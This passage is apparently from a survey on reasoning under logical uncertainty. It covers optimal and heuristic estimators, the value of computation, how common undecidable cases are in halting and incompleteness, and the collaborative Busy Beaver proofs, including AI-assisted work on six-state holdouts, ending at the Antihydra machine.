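Solved examples can take the place of advice. For instance, anyone can multiply two large random primes and ask whether the smaller factor ends in a 1. They know the answer because they chose the factors, although the question is hard for everyone else. When an agent can efficiently generate typical questions with answers like this, Kosoy gives an explicit optimal estimator. With a time budget of T steps, it works as follows:

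1. Let m be the base-2 logarithm of T, rounded down.
2. Generate m⁴ solved examples.
3. Run every program of up to m bits on every example, for T steps each.
4. Pick the program with the lowest total squared error, and run it on the new question.

If T is a million, m is 19, so the estimator tries about a million programs on 130,321 examples, taking up to 10^17 steps. The program it selects has at most 19 bits, which is too short to do much. The running time is polynomial in T, unlike that of the search for a logical inductor's prices, but the method is still far from practical. It serves as a proof that an optimal estimator exists.

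### How to score a probability for an unproved statement

MacFie reaches a similar standard by asking how to score an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements. A scoring rule is strictly proper if an agent whose probability for a statement is y gets the best expected score only by reporting y. Squared error is one such rule. Contests between software tools use cruder rules, under which "unknown" earns no points and a wrong verdict loses points.

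A proper scoring rule cannot identify a good method from a single mathematical statement, because some program has the right answer built in. Scoring a method by its worst answer doesn't work either, because it encourages an agent to ignore what it has worked out. An agent that reports 0.5 for everything never has a squared error above 0.25, while any agent that is ever on the wrong side of 0.5 has a larger worst error. Under this score, an agent that can't solve the problem exactly would do best to report 0.5 for everything.

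That leaves the average over a distribution of questions, and somebody has to choose the distribution. The number 7614829 is a seven-digit number, an odd number and a number on a licence plate, and the share of primes may differ between these families. MacFie counts the choice of family among several sources of subjectivity. These sources are a problem for the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that papers around 2100 would announce that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999.

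Uncertainty also builds up when mathematicians use one result to prove another. If a proof depends on 1,000 independent lemmas, each 99.9% likely to be true, the probability that they are all true is 37%.

An average also gives no protection against an opponent who picks the questions. The licence plate bet, for example, would be a bad idea if the friend had already factored the numbers of parked cars. MacFie considers a market in which an efficient algorithm sets prices for answers to satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of "true" and "false" makes a formula true. Unless P = NP, an efficient trader can repeatedly find mispriced formulas, and its profit exceeds some fixed amount infinitely often.

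### When another step is worth its cost

Kosoy's estimators work within a fixed time limit, but an agent often has to decide how much time to spend. In the licence plate example, an agent that hasn't looked at the last digit refuses the bet and makes nothing. Looking is worth about 19 cents, because there is a 50% chance that the digit is odd, and the agent would then accept the bet and make 39 cents on average. If the digit is odd, testing for divisibility by 3 is worth another 33 cents, because there is a one in three chance that the test saves the agent from a bet it is certain to lose.

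The expected value of a computation is how much it improves the agent's decision on average. Its net value is that improvement minus the loss from the delay. The agent should stop when no further computation, short or long, has a positive net value. Savage found that the theory of probability lacked this calculation. An agent that uses it computes a remote digit of pi only if the expected benefit of knowing the digit exceeds the loss from the delay.

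*Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (Horvitz and Klein 2013, dating from 1995) applies this idea to a propositional theorem prover that may have to act before it finishes. To test whether a conclusion follows from some premises, the prover adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and rewrites them all as clauses, each a set of alternatives joined by "or". A path picks one alternative from every clause, and it is closed if it contains both a statement and its negation. The conclusion follows exactly when every path is closed.

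For example, take the premises "p or q" and "not p" and the conclusion "q". The clauses are "p or q", "not p" and "not q", so there are two paths. One picks p and then "not p", and the other picks q and then "not q". Both are closed, so q follows.

A single open path shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, so the search can stop. If the search has examined many paths without finding an open one, the agent has some reason to think none exists. Horvitz and Klein measured the strength of this evidence on 750 random problems, each with 20 clauses, three alternatives per clause, and four basic statements. Each problem has 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) paths, although the prover can close huge groups of them at once.

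In 30% of the problems, no path was open, so the conclusion followed. In 20% of the others, the prover had still not found an open path after covering 40% of the search space. By Bayes' rule, if the prover has found no open path by that point, the probability that the conclusion follows is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 68%. When the prover sorted the alternatives first, it found open paths sooner, and had missed them in only 8% of the problems that had one by the same point. The probability was then 84%.

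Each problem had only four basic statements, so a truth table covering the 16 combinations of true and false would have settled it. The method is meant for problems where a truth table is impossible, and it needs a record of similar problems to supply figures like the 30% and the 20%.

Now suppose the agent gains 100 by acting on a true conclusion, loses 100 by acting on a false one, and gets 0 by holding back. It should act if its probability is above 50%. At the start the probability is 30%, so if it has to decide immediately, it holds back. If it searches 40% of the space first, there are two possible results:

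- With probability 56%, it finds an open path, holds back and gets 0.
- With probability 44%, it finds none. Its probability for the conclusion is now 68%, so it acts and gets about 36 on average.

The search is therefore worth 0.44 × 36, or about 16, so the agent should search if the delay would reduce its payoff by 10. If it then finds no open path, finishing the search would raise its expected payoff from about 36 to 68, an improvement of 32. If a deadline is so close that the delay from finishing would reduce the payoff by 40, and no shorter search would gain more than its delay would lose, the agent should stop and act on the conclusion without a proof.

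An agent that looks only one step ahead would wrongly decide not to start, because checking one more path out of 3.5 billion can't raise the probability from 30% to above 50% and so has no value by itself. Horvitz and Klein therefore also give a formula for the value of checking many paths. Calculating the value of a computation takes computing time too, so an agent has to use rough shortcuts or do some of the analysis in advance.

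The method is harder to apply in first-order logic, which adds the "for every" and "there is" that mathematicians need for theories such as PA. The search space can keep growing while the prover explores it, so the agent can't tell what fraction it has covered. Horvitz and Klein suggest using a probability distribution over the size of the space, based on experience with similar problems. An agent searching for a proof of the twin prime conjecture has very little relevant experience, and there may be no proof to find.

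### Estimates that presume independence

The licence plate calculation treats divisibility by 3 and divisibility by 5 as independent. That assumption holds exactly over any 15 consecutive numbers, but mathematicians often make similar assumptions that they can't check. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state the general rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If an agent has estimates for the averages of two quantities and knows nothing about how the quantities are related, it should estimate the average of their product by multiplying those averages.

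The rule gives an estimate of the number of twin primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases, and applying the rule again gives the twin prime conjecture a probability of 1.

The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It could also be wrong because the agent has missed a connection between the numbers. The same reasoning predicts, again with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, even though one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability accounts for chance but not for missed connections. For twin primes, the known connections raise the estimated number of pairs by about 30%, and until there is a proof,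 another connection might be found that changes the answer completely.

Presuming independence also lets an agent assign probabilities to questions that are resolvable in principle but need more computation than any computer can do. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that outputs 256 bits. To find out whether some 256-bit input makes it output all zeros, an agent might have to try all 2^256 inputs. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, the probability that at least one output is all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 63%. Similar reasoning suggests that Antihydra, a small program nobody has proved to halt or to run forever, never halts.

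Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they judged themselves which arguments were convincing.

To replace that judgement with a program, they define a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and outputs a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, except that it always gives a number and may revise the number when it receives another argument. They list six properties it should have:

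- It estimates a constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects bounds that somebody has proved.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- It ignores the order and repetition of arguments.
- It presumes independence when no argument points to a connection.

They know of no estimator with all six. For example, one estimator takes the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything else about them, it estimates 1/2 for each of the four combinations "both", "only A", "only B" and "neither". These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination is true.

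Another simple method works through a logic circuit gate by gate, treating the inputs to each gate as independent. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three input bits where this method estimates that the circuit outputs 1 on 47% of inputs. The correct figure is 25%, and the estimate is off because two of the gates share an input. Their own attempt to track such connections sometimes produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

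Even a perfect estimator would sometimes become less accurate after seeing a valid argument. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the agent estimates their sum as 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof moved the estimate further from the true value. The same thing happened to the agent that kept dividing 7614829. Someone who chooses which true facts to reveal can usually mislead the agent on purpose.

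Logical inductors don't solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that an inductor would not change the probability it assigns to the twin prime conjecture just because somebody gave it the argument above. It could learn to give such arguments weight after observing many that succeed, but until then it can't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digits, the agent expects each to average 4.5, so it estimates 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which lowers it to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, the correct sum. At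 the start, the agent's best guess for any later estimate should also be 90, because if it expected a lower one, it should lower its current estimate at once.

This is hard to turn into a useful test because an estimator could pass by treating questions about its own output as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also consider a condition that requires the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors, averaged, like Kosoy's condition, over a stated distribution of questions. For the basic problem of estimating the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator with this property is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem. They conjecture that other accurate estimators are intractable too.

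ARC's later work has the narrower goal of doing better than random sampling. Sampling is poor at detecting rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples, but analysing a circuit's structure can sometimes distinguish them quickly. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, describes the "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some algorithm that analyses the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well.

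*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) tests the idea on randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. The task is to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method never runs the network, and for wide networks it is more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice.

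It is still unknown whether anything similar is possible for very deep or narrow networks. Trained networks are harder because training creates hidden connections that break a presumption of independence. The 2026 paper suggests that an estimator would probably need access to the training history to find them. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists tools for this among the missing parts of a plan to estimate how often an AI system will do something rare but unacceptable.

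### Learning to choose without proving anything

An agent can also learn which choices bring high reward without first assigning every statement a probability. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer describe how in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that outputs a recommended option and a predicted reward for taking it.

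An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep ignoring the hypothesis only if the total amount by which the rewards fall short of its promises grows without limit.

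Suppose that in every round the agent can take 40 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a certain remote digit of pi is odd, with a new digit each time. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average reward of at least 49 cents. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the ticket pays 50 cents on average, so the prediction holds. An agent that kept expecting 40 cents would violate the second condition, so the agent has to learn to value the ticket properly. It does this without proving anything about pi, and it doesn't need probabilities for statements that don't affect its rewards.

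Oesterheld and his co-authors construct such an agent by having hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate their rewards run out of money. As with logical induction, the guarantee applies only in the long run. The agent also has to test every efficient hypothesis, which is acceptable when each mistake costs 40 cents but not when one mistake could end the series.

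## How common undecidable cases are in theory

To judge a method by its average results over a family of questions, an agent needs to know how much of the family is hard. The halting theorem is little help because it implies only that every halting tester that never gives a wrong answer must answer "don't know" for infinitely many programs. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (Valmari, 2013) explains why the theorem implies no more. A new tester can always store the right answer for a program that an old one couldn't decide, so no program is hard for all testers.

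Infinitely many cases can still be a vanishing share of the total. There are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up 10% of the numbers up to 100 and only 0.1% of the numbers up to a million. The asymptotic density of a set of programs is the share of programs of size n that belong to it, in the limit as n grows. A set with density 1 contains almost all large programs, though it may leave out infinitely many.

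### Random machines that fall off the tape

Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013, first published 2006) prove in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* that a fast algorithm settles the halting problem for a share of Turing machines that tends to 1 as the number of states grows. Their machines have n ordinary states and a halt state. The tape has a left end but no right end, each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and the head starts on the leftmost cell of a tape full of 0s. For each combination of state and symbol, the machine's table specifies a next state, a symbol to write and a direction to move. Each of the 2n combinations has 4(n + 1) possible entries, so there are (4(n + 1))^(2n) machines, or 20,736 when n = 2. If the head tries to move left from the leftmost cell, it falls off the tape and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting.

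The algorithm runs the machine until it halts, falls off the tape or returns to a state it has already been in. One of these must happen within n steps. If the machine halts or falls off, the algorithm outputs the answer. Otherwise it stops without one.

This works for almost all machines because a random machine with many states keeps entering new ones for a long time. Each new state leads to a table entry the machine has not used before, and half of all possible entries move the head left. The head is therefore equally likely to move left or right at each of these steps. Half of all machines fall off the tape at the first step. About 25% of such random walks are still on the tape after 10 steps, 8% after 100 steps and 0.8% after 10,000 steps. George Pólya proved in 1921 that this share goes to 0 as the number of steps grows.

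A machine with a million states has only about a 0.5% chance of returning to an earlier state within 100 steps, so at least 91% of these machines fall off the tape in that time without repeating a state. The share of machines that the algorithm leaves undecided shrinks slowly as the number of states, n, grows. It is roughly 0.8 divided by the fourth root of n, which is 2.6% for a million states and 0.8% for a hundred million.

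Hamkins and Miasnikov's proof shows that a typical random machine falls off the end of its tape before it has done anything interesting, but not that halting is easy to decide for machines that do some work. The share of machines that halt tends to 0 if falling off doesn't count as halting, and to 1 if it does. Valmari calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem is true for a reason that has little to do with the original question.

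The argument fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions, since there is no end to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. They also give a weaker result that holds for either kind of tape. A machine can't halt if no entry in its table mentions the halt state, which an algorithm can check by reading the table. Such a table has 4n possible entries for each combination of state and symbol instead of 4(n + 1), so the share of these machines is (n/(n + 1))^(2n). This is 19.8% for two states and 14.9% for ten, and it falls towards 1/e², or about 13.5%, as the number of states grows. An algorithm can therefore settle more than 13.5% of machines for any number of states. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen wrote in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015) that it was still an open question whether some algorithm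 can settle almost all machines with a two-way tape.

Some other undecidable problems are easy on almost all inputs for equally simple reasons. In the Post correspondence problem, the input is a list of pairs of words, such as (a, ab) and (bb, b). The question is whether one can choose a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, so that the left-hand words joined together spell the same thing as the right-hand words. For these two pairs the answer is yes, because a + bb and ab + b both spell "abb". No algorithm answers this question for every list. But in any solution, one word of the first pair must be the beginning of the other, so the answer is no if the list contains no such pair. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) shows that this test settles almost every list. For random lists of 20 pairs, with words of up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet,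 it leaves at most 0.04% unsettled.

### Programs that are still running

For programs of any given length, there is a critical time after which none will halt, because there are only finitely many such programs and one of those that halt is the slowest. No algorithm can compute this time for every length. But Calude and Stay (2008), in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, argue that the longer an agent has watched a program run, the less likely the program is to ever halt.

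A program that halts at step t describes the number t, because one can find t by running the program and counting the steps. A program of N bits can therefore halt only at a time that has a description of about N bits, and most large numbers have no description that short. For example, there are about two million programs of up to 20 bits. Even if each halted at a different time, halts would occur at no more than about two in a million of the first trillion steps.

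One needs a probability distribution over times to infer from the rarity of halting times that halting is improbable. Valmari explains that Calude and Stay's bound weights running times so that all times beyond k + c together have a weight below 2^−k, where c is a computable constant. The probability of halting after time k + c is therefore also below 2^−k. An agent that accepts this weighting can stop waiting fairly soon. If it instead gives every program equal weight, it can reach a very different conclusion, as results about other programming languages show.

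### Why padding keeps hard cases common

Hamkins and Miasnikov's undecided share shrinks slowly, and one might hope for an algorithm whose undecided share shrinks exponentially, as it does for the Post correspondence problem. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that no such algorithm exists for halting, whichever kind of tape the machines use. The proof, which Valmari outlines, depends on padding:

1. Take any machine M with m states. Add n − m extra states that M never reaches, and fill in their table entries in any way at all. Each result is an n-state machine that halts exactly when M does.
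2. These copies make up a share 1/(4(n + 1))^(2m) of all n-state machines. For m = 3 and n = 1,000 this is about 10^−22. A share that halved with every extra state would by then be about 10^−301.
3. So if an algorithm's undecided share shrank exponentially, then for large enough n it would be smaller than the share of copies of M. The algorithm would have to settle at least one copy.
4. To find out whether M halts, one could try the algorithm on larger and larger copies until it settled one. This would solve the halting problem for every M, which is impossible.

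In *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008) extend this approach to many other properties of programs. They also show that some natural problems are undecidable on every set of inputs with density 1, and they construct others that are undecidable on every set whose density is not 0.

Whether halting can be decided for almost all programs can depend on how much padding the programming language allows. In *Universality and Almost Decidability*, Calude and Desfontaines (2015) number the programs of an ordinary language and build two new languages from it, both able to express every computation that the original can. In the first, the code number y² runs program y, and every code number that isn't a square halts at once. Since the squares have density 0, halting is easy to decide for almost all code numbers. In the second, odd code numbers all run program 1,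 numbers divisible by 2 but not by 4 all run program 2, numbers divisible by 4 but not by 8 all run program 3, and so on. Every program has a fixed share of the code numbers, so any set with density 1 includes a copy of each program. An algorithm that decided halting on such a set would therefore decide it for every program, so no such algorithm exists.

Neither is a language that anyone would want to use. Bienvenu and colleagues instead consider optimal languages, in which programs are about as short as they can be. A language is optimal if, for any other language, there is a constant c such that translating the shortest program for any output never costs more than c extra bits. They prove that in an optimal language, no algorithm's share of errors tends to 0, where an error is either a wrong answer or no answer. The proof is about counting:

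1. Let H be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs side by side until H of them had halted, and then write down a string that none of them had printed.
2. That string has no description of n bits or fewer. H therefore has no description much shorter than n bits either, or it would lead to a short description of the string.
3. Suppose an algorithm made errors on only one in 2^d of these programs. Counting the programs that it says will halt would give H to within about 2^(n−d), and a correction of about n − d bits would give H exactly.
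4. If d is large, this is a description of H that is too short. So d can't be large, and the share of errors stays above some positive number.

That number may be different for each algorithm. But Bienvenu and colleagues find a single positive number that every algorithm's share of errors reaches at infinitely many program lengths, and tossing coins during the computation does not help. In an optimal language, the share of programs that halt has no limit and keeps fluctuating as the programs get longer.

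This changes what an agent can conclude from a long wait. Suppose the agent picks any computable deadline, such as 2^(2^n) steps for n-bit programs, and assumes that a program still running then will never halt. It is wrong only about programs that halt later, so their share of all programs must stay above some positive number. The wait needed to catch all but a small fraction of the halting programs depends on the busy beaver function, which gives the longest finite running time for programs of each size and eventually outgrows every computable function. Calude and Stay's weighting assigns hardly any weight to these very late times, although a fixed share of programs halt at them.

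The share of hard cases can be positive but far too small to notice. Suppose a language's compiler ignores any text after the end of the program. A 1,000-byte program, padded with all possible text, then accounts for a share of 256^−1000, or about 10^−2408, of all long programs. If the program defeats a tester by the diagonal argument behind the halting theorem, every padded copy also defeats it when given its own text as input. The share of hard cases therefore doesn't shrink to zero as programs get longer, but this argument guarantees only that it stays above about one in 10^2408.

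In the same language, the answer changes if the programs receive no input. Valmari proves that for any positive share, such as 1%, there is a tester that gives up on at most that share of the programs of each size. Most long programs are short programs followed by irrelevant text, so a finite table of answers for the short ones is enough, though no general method can produce that table. Valmari could not determine whether copies of each program keep a fixed share of all programs in a practical language such as C++.

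### Incompressible strings and Chaitin's theorem

A theory such as PA or ZFC leaves infinitely many sentences undecided, and the question is again what share of all sentences they make up. Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof of incompleteness provides enough examples to approach this question by counting.

Here, a string of bits is incompressible if no program of half its length or less prints it. Nearly all long strings are incompressible, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^501 programs of up to 500 bits, so fewer than one string in 10^150 is compressible.

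Chaitin's theorem implies that any consistent theory containing enough arithmetic can prove strings incompressible only up to some fixed length. Monroe (2023), in *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard*, gives a short proof along these lines:

1. Write a program that goes through all the proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some string of n bits is incompressible, and then prints that string.
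2. The program consists of a fixed part, which generates the proofs, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
3. If the search succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would print a string of a million bits, so the string would be compressible. The theory could prove this by following the program's run, and would contradict itself.
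4. A consistent theory therefore has no such proof, for this n or any larger one.

An agent that tosses a fair coin a million times can be practically certain that the resulting string is incompressible, even though such a theory can't prove that it is. If the theory proves only true statements about numbers, it can't refute the claim either. The agent gets its probability from counting programs and from knowing that fair coin tosses produced the string. It therefore has very good grounds for assigning a probability close to 1 to an independent sentence.

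To calculate what share of strings these examples make up, suppose we write sentences in bits and the sentence "x is incompressible" is always c bits longer than x. Then there are 2^(n−c) such sentences with n bits, which is a fraction 2^−c of all n-bit strings. For large n, almost all of these sentences are true and none is provable. True but unprovable sentences therefore make up at least a fixed positive share of strings at every large length. If c were 500, the guaranteed share would be below 10^−150.

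The argument works only if the language can quote strings compactly. In the usual language of PA, the number 5 is written as "the successor of" repeated five times and applied to 0, so a number with 1,000 binary digits takes at least 2^999 symbols. Only one string then fits into a sentence of any given length, and the share of these particular sentences goes to 0. Monroe therefore changes the language of PA so that numbers are written in binary.

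### Whether most true sentences are unprovable

Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, make the stronger claim that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to 0 as n grows. In their proof, they consider all strings of length n, including those that aren't sentences, and argue that the share that are provable sentences tends to 0 while the share that are true sentences stays above some positive number.

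The argument that provable sentences are rare develops Chaitin's suggestion that theorems can't be much more complex than the axioms they follow from. This is false if complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints a sentence, because PA proves "n + 1 = 1 + n" for every n, including numbers that have no short description. Calude and Jürgensen therefore subtract the length of the sentence from its complexity. They also use a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so each program has to indicate where it ends. This makes the complexity of a typical string exceed its length by an amount that grows with the length. They argue that the excess is bounded for theorems because grammar imposes regularities such as matching brackets. Theorems therefore make up a vanishing share of strings as length increases.

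But the same grammar applies to unprovable sentences, so if it makes theorems rare among strings, it makes all sentences rare. To show that true sentences are common, Calude and Jürgensen use statements that a string x is complex, and they assume that x can be any string of symbols and that the sentence is longer than x by only a fixed amount. In such a language, grammar no longer keeps sentences simple, and theorems are common too. Monroe (2022), in *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems*, observes that sentences of the form "string x has non-zero length" are provable and also have positive density.

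The two parts of Calude and Jürgensen's proof therefore need different encodings, and no ordinary encoding can satisfy both, because any sentence can be padded into a theorem. For any sentence A, true or false, the sentence "(0 = 0 or A)" is a theorem. It is six symbols longer than A in their 15-symbol alphabet, so there are at least as many theorems of length n + 6 as sentences of length n. If true sentences make up a positive share of all strings, theorems do too.

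The comparison with strings that aren't sentences is also irrelevant to an agent that has been given a sentence. Padding still works when only sentences are counted. If each extra symbol multiplies the number of sentences by at most 15, then at least one sentence in 15^6, or about 11 million, is a theorem of the form "(0 = 0 or A)". If G is a true but unprovable sentence, then "G and (0 = 0 or A)" is true and unprovable for every A, so under the same assumption the share of unprovable truths also stays above some fixed positive level as length grows.

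Rybalov (2017), in *Generic Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, proves that formal arithmetic remains incomplete no matter which set of sentences of density 0 one discards. Incompleteness therefore cannot be confined to a negligible set of sentences, unlike the hard cases of halting in Hamkins and Miasnikov's result.

One could also draw sentences by feeding coin tosses to a universal machine and reading what it prints, which favours sentences with short descriptions. Barmpalias, Cenzer and Porter (2018), in *The probability of a computable output from a random oracle*, discuss the probability that the machine prints a sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute. This probability depends on the machine. For any universal machine, there is another whose probability of printing a theorem of PA equals the first machine's probability of printing an undecidable sentence.

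### What a density says about an agent's questions

If an agent's questions are uniform random draws, it can use a density as a probability. For example, an agent that receives a random million-state machine with a one-way tape can be about 97% confident, without running it, that the machine will never halt. This figure doesn't apply to a program that somebody wrote for a purpose, because people don't write programs that fall off the tape after a few steps. Hamkins and Miasnikov make a similar point about C++. If every string of characters counted as a program, almost all programs would fail to compile and all the interesting ones would belong to a set with density 0, so a theorem about almost all programs would imply nothing about the ones that run.

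A density also doesn't help with the cases that an algorithm leaves undecided. Calude and Desfontaines consider an agent whose program is outside the set of easy cases. The hard programs that halt and the hard programs that run forever both have density 0, so the densities don't favour either answer. The agent needs other information about the program, such as what it computes or how similar programs have behaved.

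Whether rare hard cases matter depends on where the questions come from. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, takes exponential time on inputs that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed. Gilman and colleagues note that people use it hundreds of times a day and that it almost always works quickly, because such inputs don't arise in practice. Cryptographers, however, look for problems that are hard almost all the time. Open conjectures also tend to be hard, since nobody has managed to settle them. An agent that works on open conjectures should therefore expect far more hard cases than a uniform count of sentences would suggest, while one that checks ordinary software may meet far fewer. Records of which questions people have settled, such as surveys of small Turing machines and the results of program checkers, give more direct evidence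 of how often each agent will meet hard cases.

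## How many cases stay undecided among small programs and known open problems

The most complete record of which cases are settled covers very small Turing machines. Only finitely many machines have a given number of states, so people can go through all of them and count the ones they can't decide. This count covers small machines, which asymptotic density leaves out because it describes only what happens as machines grow.

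The work centres on the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It concerns Turing machines that have a tape infinite in both directions, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start with a 0 in every cell. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state machine takes. Anyone who knows BB(n) can decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine that is still running after that will never stop. So no algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n, but people can still work out individual values, the first four of which are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

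### Settling every five-state machine

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is BB(5) meant proving that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. Allen Brady, who had proved the value of BB(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of that value by bbchallenge, an online collaboration whose contributors mostly have no academic post. A contributor known only as mxdys completed the proof in 2024 in Coq (since renamed Rocq), which checks proofs line by line, as Lean does.

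A five-state machine's table has ten entries. Each can hold one of 20 instructions or stay blank, so there are 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion, tables. The proof avoids most of them by starting with an empty table and running the machine until it needs a blank entry. It then makes one copy of the machine for each useful way to fill that entry, and continues with each copy. This skips tables that differ only in entries the machine never reaches or in the names of the states, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

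| How the proof settled the machine | Machines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running it until it halted or fell into a loop | 175,373,810 | 96.69% |
| Closed set described by short blocks of tape | 6,005,142 | 3.31% |
| Closed set described by repeated words | 6,577 | 0.004% |
| Closed set described by a finite automaton | 40 | 0.00002% |
| Running it for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 | 0.0001% |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 | 0.00001% |
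| Individual proof | 13 | 0.000007% |

A machine is in a loop if it returns to the same configuration (the same state, tape and head position), or to the same configuration shifted along the tape. For machines that never repeat themselves, the proof that they never halt uses a closed set of configurations. This set contains the starting configuration, contains none in which the machine halts, and has no step leading out of it. The same kind of argument shows that a bishop that starts on a white square never reaches a black one, without listing any of its routes. The difficulty is finding a set that is simple enough to check.

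About 27% of the machines, or 48 million, halt. All but 183 of these halted within the step limits of the loop test, which fits Calude and Stay's claim that most programs stop quickly or never halt.

The last 13 machines each needed a separate proof that they run forever. One of them, Skelet #1, enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, too many to simulate one by one. It is named after Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, whose 2003 program left 43 five-state machines unsettled. All 13 were either on his list or among those he said he had solved by hand, so the same machines were hard to settle in two independent efforts twenty years apart.

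Hard cases would make up an even smaller share of a random sample of tables than of the enumerated machines. One of the enumerated machines writes a 0, moves right and stays in the same state forever. It uses only one entry, so it stands for 21^9 tables, or nearly 5% of the total. Hard machines use most of their entries, so each stands for very few tables.

Coq can check the proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), reports that Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's model Claude to translate the proof into Lean in July 2026, except for two of the hardest machines, whose proofs followed later that month. If the result is wrong, two separate proof checkers have now missed the error.

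### The six-state machines that remain

The same enumeration method produces about 33 billion six-state machines. In May 2023, researchers had 1,458,704 holdouts, machines that nobody had yet proved to halt or to run forever. By 30 October 2026, the number had fallen 99.9% to 1,303, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, so about one machine in 25 million was still undecided.

Many of the 1,303 are equivalent, meaning an answer for one would give the answer for another. Counting each equivalent group once leaves 608. Lists since June 2024 have omitted at least some of the known equivalents, so their totals are not directly comparable with earlier ones. BusyBeaverWiki records 4,408 holdouts on the list of November 2024, 1,416 a year later, and 999 at the end of August 2026.

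The number then fell by 391 in two months, nearly as much as in the previous nine months. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of the progress in September to the increasing use of AI systems to solve holdouts. AI also helped with machines that have two states and five symbols. A contributor used GPT-6 and an AI prover called Aristotle to produce Lean proofs for most of the 22 that came off an unofficial list that autumn. By early November Rocq had confirmed all 22, which left 37 holdouts.

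Some of the remaining six-state machines may halt, but only after more steps than any computer could run. The current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Proving that such a machine halts requires finding a rule that summarises huge numbers of steps at once.

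Adding one state makes the task much larger. There were still 12,765,773 seven-state holdouts in November 2026, although far fewer people have worked on them. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), but note that similar earlier predictions were wrong.

### Antihydra

The best-known holdout is a six-state machine called Antihydra, which mxdys noticed in June 2024. Its table has only 11 instructions, but another contributor, Racheline, found that it carries out a simple calculation. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a version that amounts to the following:

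1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
3. If the counter is now −1, halt.
4. Otherwise multiply the number by 1.5, round down, and go back to step 2.

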